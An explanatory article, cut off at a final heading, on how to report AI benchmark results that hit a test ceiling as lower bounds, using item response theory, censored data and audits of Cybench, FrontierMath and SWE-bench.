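# Reporting Capability Results at Test Ceilings as Lower Bounds

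## Basic ideas of test ceilings, item pools and lower bounds

A test ceiling is the level of ability above which a test no longer separates strong examinees from stronger ones. Teachers see this when half a class gets full marks, and it is now common in tests of AI systems. Suppose an AI system solves all 40 programming tasks in a test. The score of 100% is an exact record of its performance on those tasks, but we cannot tell from it how the system would do on harder ones. It might solve far more demanding tasks, or it might fail on slightly harder ones.

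A similar result appeared in April 2026, when Anthropic published the system card (the test report that accompanies a model) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had run the model ten times on each of 35 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public benchmark of computer-security skill, and every attempt succeeded. The company concluded that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about current models. Other tests in the card still left room for improvement, and a reader could not have predicted their results from the 100% on Cybench alone. The model scored 0.83 on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which the system must reproduce known weaknesses in open-source software. In trials by outside testers, it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, which the card estimated would take an expert more than ten hours, but it could not complete another simulation, of a network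 that runs industrial equipment.

Models now reach test ceilings quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

### Items, pools and saturation

An item is one question or task in a test. The item pool is all the items the test can draw on, also called a task suite in AI agent testing and an item bank in educational testing. The examinee is the person or system taking the test. For AI agents, this is usually a model together with its scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and work in several steps. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, treats the combination as the subject of the test because the scaffold contributes substantially to the score. A score of 40 out of 40 is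 therefore a result for the model in a particular set-up, rather than for the model alone.

An examinee's ability and an item's difficulty are positions on the same scale. The intelligence test that Alfred Binet introduced in 1905 used age as that scale. Weiss (2011) explains in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* that Binet placed an item at the ten-year level if about half of ten-year-olds answered it correctly. Perhaps 35% of nine-year-olds and 85% of eleven-year-olds would answer the same item correctly. The time horizons that the research organisation METR publishes for AI systems rest on a similar idea, but use the time a task takes humans instead of a child's age.

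Weiss illustrates the test with a pool of 210 items that runs from a mental age of five to a mental age of 15. A child who answers every item correctly has a mental age of at least 15, but the pool has no harder items to show whether it is higher. (Binet's own procedure uses "ceiling level" differently, for the level at which a particular child fails every item.) Examinees reach a test's ceiling gradually. Weiss and Şahin (2024), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe how the proportion of correct answers approaches 1.0 as the items become too easy for an examinee, until scores no longer reflect real differences between strong examinees.

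A test is saturated when the strongest examinees score at or near its ceiling. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks for language models and found high or very high saturation in 29. They define a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores are too close together to distinguish statistically and are also near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. They use the term stagnation when the leading models' scores cluster far below that level.

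The count of 29 needs some care because the index behind it measures only how closely the top scores bunch together. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap, and uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling. Some of the 29 may therefore be benchmarks on which the leading models are stuck well short of full marks. The result also depends on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues treat a benchmark of *n* items as if it had only √*n*, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. When they used the full *n* instead, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. It seems safe to say that saturation is widespread, but the exact share is less certain.

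If a benchmark is valid and models have truly mastered its task, saturation is a sign of progress rather than a fault, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. Scores near the top are then enough for someone who only needs to know whether a system can do those tasks, but they don't show how much more it can do.

### From ability and difficulty to a probability

An item response model is a formula that gives the probability of a correct answer from ability and difficulty. The simplest bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

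$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\theta - b))}$$

Here θ (theta) is the examinee's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. It is 0.50 when ability equals difficulty, 0.88 when ability is two units higher, 0.98 when it is four units higher, and 0.12 when it is two units lower. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, compares the scale to degrees Celsius because distances on it have a meaning but its zero is a convention. One system therefore can't be described as "twice as able" as another.

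The formula shows the problem with a score of 40 of 40. If all 40 tasks have difficulty 0 and, for a given ability, success on one task does not affect success on the others (the textbook term is local independence), the chance of a perfect score is P^40. The last column of the table below gives the chance that the same system solves one much harder task, of difficulty 8.

| Ability θ | Chance of 40 out of 40 | Chance on one task of difficulty 8 |
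|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 91% | 12% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 88% |

A system with an ability of 2 would almost never produce the perfect record, so the record is good evidence against an ability that low. The record barely distinguishes an ability of 6 from one of 10, although a system at 6 would usually fail the hard task and a system at 10 would usually solve it. The answers therefore give a lower bound on ability but no upper bound.

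A point estimate is a single number given as the best guess of an ability. After 40 successes out of 40, the answers alone don't determine a best guess, because every increase in θ makes the perfect record slightly more probable. They can still support a lower bound, which is a claim that the ability is at least a given value, at a stated confidence and under stated assumptions.

More items of the same difficulty would raise the ceiling only slowly, and a handful of harder items would raise it more. When ability is far above an item's difficulty, each further unit of ability divides the chance of failure by about 2.7, so a tester needs about 2.7 times as many such items to raise the ceiling by one unit.

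The Rasch model is a simplification that treats all items as equally good at separating weaker from stronger examinees and ignores lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Larger models add one parameter for how sharply an item separates examinees and another for guessing. The item writer's opinion is also a poor source for the difficulties used in these models. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a publication on statistical models for AI evaluation. The announcement, NIST's *New Report*, describes an analysis of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions. The difficulty labels assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to the difficulties that NIST estimated from the models' answers. A task that looks harder to a person may therefore not be harder for an AI system.

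### Censored scores

If a man who weighs 170 kg steps on a bathroom scale that stops at 150 kg, the display shows 150. An honest record of his weight would be "150 kg or more". Statisticians call such a value censored, meaning that the case stays in the data but the observer knows only that its value is at or above a limit. Likewise, a censored test score shows only that the true value is at or above the test's limit.

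Truncation loses more information, because a clinic that discards the record of everyone who exceeds the scale's limit can't even tell how many such people there were. For example, three patients weigh 90, 120 and 170 kg, so their true average is about 127 kg, but the scale only reads up to 150 kg. A clinic that discards the heaviest patient's record gets an average of 105 kg. A clinic that records his weight as exactly 150 kg gets 120 kg, which is closer but still wrong. A clinic that records it as "150 kg or more" can correctly report that the average is at least 120 kg.

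People who report AI results can make both mistakes. Recording 100% as an exact measure of ability treats a censored value as a complete one. Leaving systems that reached the top out of a history of scores, perhaps because their results no longer seemed informative, truncates the data, and the remaining scores understate how far the field has come. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview card that it was considering whether to keep reporting benchmarks like Cybench at all. There are good reasons to retire such a benchmark, but a history of results should keep the last entry and mark it as censored.

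Unlike a maximum reading on the scale, a perfect test score depends partly on luck. The scale will never show 150 kg for a person who weighs 140 kg, but in the Rasch example, a system with an ability of 4 has a 48% chance of solving all 40 tasks, and one with an ability of 3 still has a chance of about 14%. No fixed ability separates systems that get a perfect score from those that don't, so a lower bound from a test needs a confidence level.

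A result can also be censored for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the items. In the outside tests of Mythos Preview, performance was still improving at the highest limit on tokens (the units of text that a model processes), so Anthropic described those results as a lower bound. The token budget ran out while the pool still had tasks that the model had not solved. Budget, prompting and tools together make up elicitation, which is how testers bring out what an AI system can do.

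### What a score of 40 out of 40 is a score of

People use a result like 40 of 40 to support three different claims, and they often slide from one to another without notice.

The most modest claim is a success rate on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. A single run does not quite settle this rate, because an AI system can solve a task once and fail it the next time. Repeated attempts reduce that doubt, and little remains for the 35 challenges that Anthropic ran ten times each, since all 350 attempts succeeded.

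A success rate on tasks like these is a larger claim. NIST calls this generalized accuracy, meaning performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The items are now a sample, and the 350 successes are weaker evidence than they appear because they cover only 35 different tasks. For this reason, NIST's confidence intervals are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models that differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions do not differ significantly on the wider universe. For 40 of 40, the lower bound on this rate is about 93% at 95% confidence, provided that the tasks are a random sample of the wider set, which is a strong condition. Cybench took its challenges from four competitions, and Anthropic left out five challenges because of limits in its infrastructure, so the remaining 35 are not a random sample of all security tasks.

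Neither success rate applies to harder tasks. Predicting performance on those requires a position on an ability scale, which in turn requires known difficulties and an item response model that fits the data. A lower bound on ability then gives a minimum chance of success even on tasks outside the test. A system with an ability of at least 3 has at least an even chance on a task of difficulty 3, whether or not anyone has tried it on one. For a task of difficulty 8, the same bound gives a minimum chance of only 0.7%, but this is no reason to expect failure, because the true ability may be far higher than 3.

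Evaluators can report a ceiling result in a fixed order. They first examine the test's ceiling, since a score of 90% may already be close to it and a score of 100% on very hard tasks may still be very informative. They then check the scoring method, because some methods produce a definite number even when the answers don't justify one. Next, they calculate a lower bound and check its assumptions, since a faulty grader or a leaked answer can make even the bound too high. They should report a bound, and use it in comparisons and decisions, only if it passes those checks.

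## Finding the level at which a test stops measuring

A tester can calculate where a test's ceiling lies before anyone takes the test, because the ceiling depends on the items, not on the answers. This requires the difficulty of each item and a measure of how useful that item is for measuring a given level of ability. The real ceiling may be lower than the calculated one if the answer key contains mistakes, the grader rejects good answers or examinees run out of time.

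### Item information and the standard error

An item is most useful when its outcome is uncertain. If a system has a 99% chance of solving a task, a success is hardly news, because a somewhat weaker system would probably have solved it too. Item information is the measure of this usefulness. Under the Rasch model, it is the probability of a correct answer times the probability of a wrong one:

$$I_{\text{item}}(\theta) = P(1-P)$$

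Item information is largest, at 0.25, when ability equals difficulty. It falls to 0.105 when ability is two units above difficulty and to 0.018 when it is four units above, so about 14 items that are four units too easy provide as much information as one item whose difficulty equals the examinee's ability. Test information, *I*(θ), is the sum of item information across the test's items.

The standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimated ability. It follows from test information through a short argument about the number of correct answers:

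- Each answer counts as 1 or 0 and has a variance of P(1−P). If the answers are independent for a given ability, their variances add up, so the number of correct answers has a variance of *I* and typically strays from its expected value by √*I*.
- The Rasch curve has a slope of P(1−P), so the expected number of correct answers rises by about *I* for each unit of ability. One more correct answer therefore raises the estimated ability by about 1/*I*.
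- A typical deviation of √*I* answers shifts the estimate by √*I* × 1/*I*, which is 1/√*I*.

$$SE(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{I(\theta)}}$$

Suppose a pool has 50 items, ten at each of the difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and every examinee answers all of them. For an examinee with ability 3, the ten hardest items contribute 0.197 each, and the easier groups contribute 0.105, 0.045, 0.018 and 0.007 per item. The total is 3.71, and the standard error is 1/√3.71, or 0.52. The table repeats this calculation for other abilities. Its last column shows roughly how far apart two examinees near each ability must be before their results would normally differ significantly at the 95% level.

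| Ability θ | Expected score | Test information | Standard error | Gap needed to separate two examinees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.53 | 0.34 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 81% | 6.14 | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 91% | 3.71 | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 96% | 1.77 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 98% | 0.73 | 1.17 | 3.2 |

Precision declines gradually, so the tester has to decide how large a standard error is acceptable for the test's purpose. This pool's ceiling is at an ability of about 2.9 if the limit is 0.5, and about 4.7 if the limit is 1. Both ceilings are above the difficulty of the hardest items, because an examinee with an ability of 3 still fails about a quarter of them.

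The standard errors near the bottom of the table are too small. An examinee with an ability of 5 has a 46% chance of answering all 50 items correctly, and one with an ability of 4 has a 13% chance. A perfect score gives no finite estimate of ability, so no standard error applies to it.

The example pool spreads its items evenly, but many tests do not. Weiss describes a typical 50-item test whose items all have average difficulty and separate examinees sharply around that point. Its standard error is only 0.12 for an average examinee but exceeds 0.50 for someone 1.8 standard deviations above the average. In a small simulation with a test like this, examinees near that higher level scored 0.50 too high on average, and their scores varied almost six times as much as their true abilities. At 2.4 standard deviations, the ceiling made the spread of scores shrink again. A narrow spread among strong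 examinees may therefore come from the test rather than from similar abilities.

All these calculations also assume that the model fits the data and that the item difficulties are correct. Benton (2021), in *Item response theory, computer adaptive testing and the risk of self-deception*, points out that testing programmes often estimate difficulties from a few hundred students. An adaptive test selects the items that appear most informative, so it tends to choose those whose usefulness the estimates exaggerate. Benton used data from 159 school exams to compare adaptive with fixed selection of items, judging each by how well the shortened test predicted students' other results. The benefits of adaptive selection were not always as large as the standard calculations suggested. The difficulties of the hardest items matter most for finding a ceiling, and they are often the least certain because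 few examinees have solved those items.

### Why an examinee may not get the hardest items

Adaptive tests are meant to avoid the problem with Weiss's 50-item test. Weiss and Şahin explain that a well-designed adaptive test gives each examinee items that they have about a 50% chance of answering correctly. This requires a pool with items at the examinee's level. Once even the hardest items are too easy, the success rate rises. Getting 85% correct would be unremarkable on an ordinary school exam, but on an adaptive test it is a warning that the examinee may be beyond the pool's useful range.

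Tests often have few hard items. In conventional test construction, according to Weiss, developers usually drop items that nearly everyone in the trial group gets right or wrong, because such items add little to the test's reliability for that group. This removes the hard items needed to measure a much stronger examinee. Writing new ones is also expensive. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the cost rises ever more steeply with difficulty because few experts can write and check such items. Their economic model assumes this steepness and they did not measure it, but it seems plausible for research-level tasks.

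Even when a pool has hard items, the testing programme's rules may keep them from an examinee. Many programmes limit how often an item may appear, since an item that thousands of people have seen can leak. The hardest items can reach this limit quickly if every strong examinee needs the same few. Programmes also set content quotas, such as a minimum number of geometry questions in a mathematics test. If the hardest geometry question is much easier than the hardest algebra question, a strong examinee has to answer some items that are too easy.

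A ten-item adaptive test from the example pool shows the effect. For an examinee with an ability of 4, the ten items of difficulty 2 give a standard error of 0.98, already worse than the 0.75 from all 50 items. If the rules allow only four of those ten, and the other six items have difficulty 1, the standard error rises by 23%, to 1.20. For an examinee with an ability of 2, it rises by only 7%, from 0.63 to 0.68. Limits on the pool therefore reduce precision most for the strongest examinees, and the test they take can have a lower ceiling than the whole pool.

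AI benchmarks usually give every system the same items, but technical problems can shrink the pool. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs only 484 of them because the other 16 do not work reliably on its computers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the largest possible effect on a score at 3.2 percentage points. Epoch AI expects the real effect to be far smaller because other systems had already solved 11 of the 16 tasks at least once.

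### Why the best possible score may be below 100%

The Rasch model assumes that a sufficiently able examinee will almost certainly be marked correct on any item. This assumption fails if the answer key is wrong or the grader rejects a valid solution. An examinee who answers every question correctly then scores less than 100%, and greater ability would not raise the score.

Suppose a test has 200 items of difficulty 0, and 12 of them have a wrong answer in the key. A system that answers all 200 correctly gets credit for 188, a score of 94%. A much stronger system would also score 94%. Because the system has a perfect record on the 188 sound items, its result gives only a lower bound on its ability. Someone who did not know about the errors would apply the Rasch formula and report an ability of 2.75 with a standard error of 0.30, which looks like a precise measurement well below the ceiling.

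The pattern of failures can reveal a faulty answer key. If the system's ability were 2.75, it would fail different items on different runs. With a faulty key, it keeps failing the same 12 items, and so does every other strong system. Someone still has to read those items, because a very hard item produces the same pattern. A statistical analysis cannot easily distinguish faulty items from hard ones, because it assigns a high difficulty to any item that every system fails. A pool with many faulty items can therefore appear to measure much higher levels of ability than it does.

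#### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, the hardest of which would take a specialist several days. Epoch AI, which runs it, announced in May 2026 on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. This left 338 problems, including 43 in Tier 4, the hardest group.

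If each of those errors had caused the grader to reject a correct answer, a flawless mathematician would have scored only 58% on the old set. The true ceiling was probably higher, since some errors may not have affected the grading of a correct answer, but it was still low enough to hide part of what the models could do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores were higher across the board on the corrected set, while the ranking of the models stayed similar. The leader at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

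Epoch had already found problems with two Tier 4 items in January. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that one was a fault in the grader, so Epoch could regrade the old answers without rerunning the models. Evaluators can only regrade if they keep the answers as well as the scores.

#### SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench Verified gives a system the code of a real software project and a description of a fault to fix. Automated tests that the system cannot see determine whether the fix counts. OpenAI selected the 500 tasks in 2024 from 1,699 candidates that software engineers had reviewed. The best published score then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

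OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit. It covered 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct fix did not need. One task's tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the description, so a working fix with a different function name failed.
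- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI reviewed, which it chose from those its model often failed. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If a system could not pass any of those by working properly from the description, the best attainable score would be about 84%. A score of 80.9% would then be about three points below the ceiling, rather than 19. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%, so a benchmark's ceiling may be lower than its published error rate suggests. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

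Some systems nevertheless solved tasks that should have been almost impossible. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release history.

OpenAI then looked for signs that models had seen the benchmark in training. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the correct fix, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description. Gemini did so for one task given only the task's ID number. GPT-5 could have revealed the answers in its questions, so a second model checked the strongest cases for this. The experiment is good evidence that each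 model had seen some of the tasks, but it does not show how much this raised their scores.

Scores have since gone well beyond 84%. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, put Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on 1 September 2026 in its *SWE-bench Verified* results. If that figure covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only 15 and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that the engineers judged faulty. It may have memorized the fixes or be good at guessing what unseen tests require. The engineers may also have been too strict in calling some tasks nearly impossible. Whichever explanations apply, the last 13 points are poor evidence of greater programming skill.

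#### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew its recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as potentially faulty, and OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives an overall estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

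Systems can pass broken tasks, so subtracting this 30% from 100% does not give the ceiling. A score of 80.3% means about 144 failures, so even by the lower count of broken tasks, the leading system must have passed at least 56 of them. One reason is that some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers found this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, against 4.1% in the review with AI agents. Overly strict tests lower scores and lenient ones raise them, so an audit must count the two separately to be useful for estimating a ceiling. The earlier contamination check found that models had also memorized some SWE-bench Pro tasks, but less often and less completely than SWE-bench Verified tasks.

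### What crowded leaderboards can show

A full audit takes months of expert work. The scores of the leading systems offer a quicker sign of a ceiling, and the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues turns them into a number between 0 and 1. With *s*₁ for the best score and *s*₅ for the fifth-best, the formula is:

$$S = \exp(-R^2), \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_{\text{gap}}}$$

A value of 1 means the five scores are identical. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above, and 14 of their 60 benchmarks had very high saturation.

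For example, suppose the best score on a 400-item benchmark is 94% and the fifth-best is 92%. The method counts the 400 items as only 20 (the square root), which gives a standard error of 8 points and an index of 0.94, or very high saturation. With all 400 items, the standard error would be 1.8 points and the index 0.29, which counts as low. The cut-off of 0.7 is also stricter than a conventional 95% test. It requires a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors, whereas scores 1.9 standard errors apart are still indistinguishable under the conventional test. The index is therefore a reason to examine a benchmark more closely, not a measurement of its ceiling.

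Of the features examined in the study, age and size had the most consistent associations with saturation. Saturation was high in 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, although this difference alone was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but the method partly guarantees this result, because more items reduce the standard error. If the benchmark in the example had 10,000 items and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.94 to 0.74.

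Several other precautions made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice or similar formats, and questions generated from templates did not differ significantly from others. Benchmarks in several languages seemed to stay unsaturated longer than English-only ones, but they were also younger. Keeping test questions private had no visible effect either, but the sample contained only four private benchmarks, too few to rule out a benefit. OpenAI's findings on SWE-bench Verified are a good reason to keep questions private anyway.

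Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, but the comparison is not conclusive because the groups differed in age overall. Of the 60 benchmarks, 40 had documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or overlap with training data. Those 40 were more saturated but also older, so it is unclear whether the problems contributed.

### Checking a test before reading its scores

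Time and token limits can keep an examinee's score below the level that the items could measure. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath runs, a model must submit its answer after using 660,000 tokens, and the run ends at one million. If many failures occur at such a limit, a larger budget might raise the score even with the same model and problems. Epoch's limits for SWE-bench Verified seem to matter much less, because models rarely reached them unless they were stuck in a loop.

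Before interpreting a high score, a reader can check four things:

1. How many items are near the top of the ability range? An item two units below an examinee gives less than half the information of one at the right level. If even the hardest items are that far below the strongest examinees, the test can barely separate them.
2. What is the success rate on the hardest fifth of the items? In the example pool, an examinee with an ability of 3 scores 91% overall but only 73% on the hardest fifth. At an ability of 5, the figures are 98% and 95%, and hardly any useful failures remain.
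3. What is the known error rate? Only items that reject correct answers lower the attainable maximum, so the reader needs to know the kind of error as well as the number. If nobody has audited the test, the items that every strong system fails are the place to start.
4. How many failed attempts ended at a time or token limit? If there are many, the score depends on the budget as well as on the difficulty of the items.

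## What adaptive tests report when every answer is correct

An adaptive test chooses each item based on the answers so far, so it needs to re-estimate ability after every answer. The standard estimation method has no finite result for an examinee who has answered every item correctly. Testing programmes and AI evaluators still want a number, and several other methods produce one, but it depends heavily on choices made before the test began.

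### The test from the first item to the last

*Computer-Adaptive Testing* (Linacre, 2000) describes a child with an ability of 50 taking an arithmetic test on a scale from 0 to 100. The child solves items at difficulties 30 and 40, then fails one at 50. The computer drops to 45 and then raises the difficulty again. The child solves items at 45, 48 and 52 but fails at 54 and 51. The estimate settles near 50 because failures lower it and successes raise it.

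If an examinee makes no mistakes, an adaptive test keeps moving to harder items until the pool has nothing harder. Suppose an examinee answers every item correctly on a test that uses the 50-item Rasch pool from the previous section, which has ten items at each of the difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The test starts from an estimate of 0 and always picks the unused item whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate, because that item is the most informative under the Rasch model. It updates the estimate using the posterior mode, a Bayesian method explained in the part on finite estimates below.

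| Items answered | Difficulty of the latest item | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.92 |
| 11 | 2 | 2.59 |
| 16 | 2 | 3.08 |
| 22 | 1 | 3.25 |
| 50 | −2 | 3.37 |

The seventh through sixteenth items given are the hardest in the pool. The remaining 34, two-thirds of the pool, get easier and raise the estimate by only 0.3. Even the rise from 1.92 to 3.08 over the ten hardest items comes from answering more items of the same difficulty.

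Linacre lists four reasons for an adaptive test to stop: the pool is empty, the test has reached its maximum length, the standard error is small enough, or the estimate is far enough from a pass mark. If the example test stops at a standard error of 0.5, an examinee of average ability finishes after about 18 items. For the examinee who answers every item correctly, the standard error is still 0.59 after all 50 items, so the test ends only because the items run out. If a test log lists an empty pool or the maximum length as the reason for stopping, the result is worth checking for a ceiling.

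The pass-mark rule works much better when every answer is correct. Linacre's version ends the test once the estimate is two standard errors from the pass mark. With a pass mark of 0, an examinee who answers every item correctly passes after seven items. That decision is sound even though the test doesn't establish how far above the mark the examinee is.

### Why maximum likelihood has no finite answer

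Maximum likelihood, the standard method, picks the ability at which the recorded answers would have been most probable. If the answers are independent for a given ability, this probability (the likelihood) is a product with one factor for each item: P for a correct answer and 1−P for a wrong one. For a short record of five Rasch items of difficulty 2, all correct, it is:

$$L(\theta) = P^5 = \left[\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\theta-2))}\right]^5$$

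The likelihood is 3% at an ability of 2, 53% at 4, 91% at 6 and 99.8% at 10. It approaches 100% without reaching it, so a higher ability always fits the answers slightly better and there is no best estimate. *Post-hoc simulation study of computerized adaptive testing*, which compared scoring methods for the Korean Medical Licensing Examination, also notes that when every answer is correct, the likelihood keeps rising with ability, as the response curve of a single item does.

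If one of the five answers is wrong, the likelihood becomes P⁴(1−P), which peaks at an ability of 3.39 and then falls, because a much stronger examinee would probably not have missed the item.

Under the Rasch model, the maximum likelihood estimate is the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. If a test-taker answers four out of five questions correctly, the estimate is the ability at which the average probability of a correct answer is 0.8. Five out of five would require a probability of 1, which no finite ability gives. Every remedy has to change this equation or replace its result.

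### Ways to get a finite number

The simplest remedy is to cap the estimate. Han (2016), in *Maximum Likelihood Score Estimation Method With Fences for Short-Length Tests*, explains that testing programmes often set upper and lower limits and report the limit if the likelihood has no peak. With a cap of 4, the examinee in the example gets 4, and so would someone who solved 500 such items. An assigned constant is similar but applies only to perfect records. Under the rule "one unit above the hardest item", the five-item record gets 3.

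A scorer can also deduct a fraction of a point, though the deduction doesn't correspond to anything the examinee did. Taking half a point off one of the five answers leaves 4.5 out of 5, or a P of 0.9, and maximum likelihood then gives 2 + ln 9, or about 4.2. Taking off a quarter of a point would give about 4.9.

Bayesian methods add an assumption about how common each level of ability is. This assumption is the prior, usually a normal distribution around the average examinee. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each ability is after the test. The posterior mode is its peak and the posterior mean is its average. With a prior that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, the mode for the five-item record is where:

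$$5(1-P) = \frac{\theta}{\sigma^2}$$

The left side is the upward pull of the five correct answers, and the right side is the prior's pull towards 0, which weakens as the prior widens. The posterior mode is 2.2 when the prior's standard deviation is 1, 3.5 when it is 2, and 4.8 when it is 4. The posterior mean is 2.2 when the standard deviation is 1 and 3.8 when it is 2.

An examinee with an ability of 2.2 would get all five items right only about 5% of the time. The estimate is still reasonable if the prior is correct, because abilities above 2 are then rare and some lucky examinees of lower ability also get perfect records. Bock and Mislevy, in *Adaptive EAP Estimation of Ability in a Microcomputer Environment*, point out that the posterior mean has the smallest average squared error of any estimate over the whole population, and that it gives finite and plausible values for perfect records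 if the prior is not flat. A flat prior treats all abilities as equally likely, so it adds nothing to the likelihood and the original problem returns.

The prior also determines much of the reported error. For the five-item record, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.7 with the narrow prior and 1.1 with the wider one. A report of "2.2, with a standard error of 0.7" looks like an ordinary measurement, although five correct answers set no upper limit on the examinee's ability.

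Warm's weighted likelihood corrects a bias that maximum likelihood has in short tests by adding a small term to the slope of the log-likelihood. For Rasch items of equal difficulty, this has the same effect as adding one item that the examinee gets half right. Five correct answers out of five on items of difficulty 2 then count as 5.5 out of 6, and the estimate is 2 + ln 11, or about 4.4. This method needs no prior or cap, but its result depends on the length of the test. Fifty out of fifty at the same difficulty would give about 6.6.

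Han's remedy adds two imaginary items, called "fences", to each record. A very easy one is always scored as correct and a very hard one as incorrect, so every record contains both a success and a failure. Şahin and Boztunç Öztürk (2019), in *Analyzing the Maximum Likelihood Score Estimation Method with Fences in ca-MST*, give −3.5 and 3.5 as example difficulties. They set the fences' discrimination to 3, so the probability of success changes three times as steeply with ability as it does for a Rasch item. With these settings, the five-item record gets an ability estimate of 3.3. Quantargo's *mlef methods* documents an R routine for this method, with default difficulties of ±5 and a discrimination of 5. Those defaults give the same record an estimate of 4.5.

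| Method | Choice made before the test | Estimate for five correct answers at difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | None | No finite value |
| Cap | Highest value of 4 | 4.0 |
| Assigned constant | One unit above the hardest item | 3.0 |
| Altered record | Half a point off one answer | 4.2 |
| Posterior mode | Prior SD of 1 | 2.2 |
| Posterior mode | Prior SD of 2 | 3.5 |
| Posterior mode | Prior SD of 4 | 4.8 |
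| Posterior mean | Prior SD of 1 | 2.2 |
| Posterior mean | Prior SD of 2 | 3.8 |
| Weighted likelihood | Form of the bias correction | 4.4 |
| Fences | Difficulty ±3.5, discrimination 3 | 3.3 |
| Fences | Difficulty ±5, discrimination 5 | 4.5 |

The answers are identical in every row, so the estimates range from 2.2 to 4.8 only because the methods differ. An examinee with an ability of 2.2 would have a 14% chance of solving an item of difficulty 4, while one with an ability of 4.8 would have a 69% chance. Predictions of performance on harder work based on the point estimate would therefore depend almost entirely on the choice of method. The answers do support a lower bound, which the next section calculates.

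### Switching methods during the test

Many programmes use more than one of these methods within a test. *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* describes a common arrangement in which the posterior mean guides item selection early on, when all-correct records are common, and maximum likelihood gives the final score. Test developers often prefer maximum likelihood for the final score because a prior pulls scores towards the average. However, if an examinee has still answered every item correctly at the end, maximum likelihood cannot give a finite score, and the programme needs another rule.

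The simulations in *Computerized Adaptive Testing Provides Reliable and Efficient Depression Measurement* used the posterior mode until a mixed pattern of answers appeared, then switched to another estimation method. Under such a rule, a perfect record never triggers the switch, so a prior that the designers meant as a temporary aid determines the final score.

Mixing scoring methods can also rank examinees in the wrong order. Suppose a programme scores ordinary records by maximum likelihood and perfect ones by the posterior mode, with a prior standard deviation of 1. On the five items of difficulty 2, an examinee with four correct answers gets 3.4 and an examinee with five gets 2.2. Scoring both records by the same method prevents this reversal.

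### Comparisons on simulated examinees

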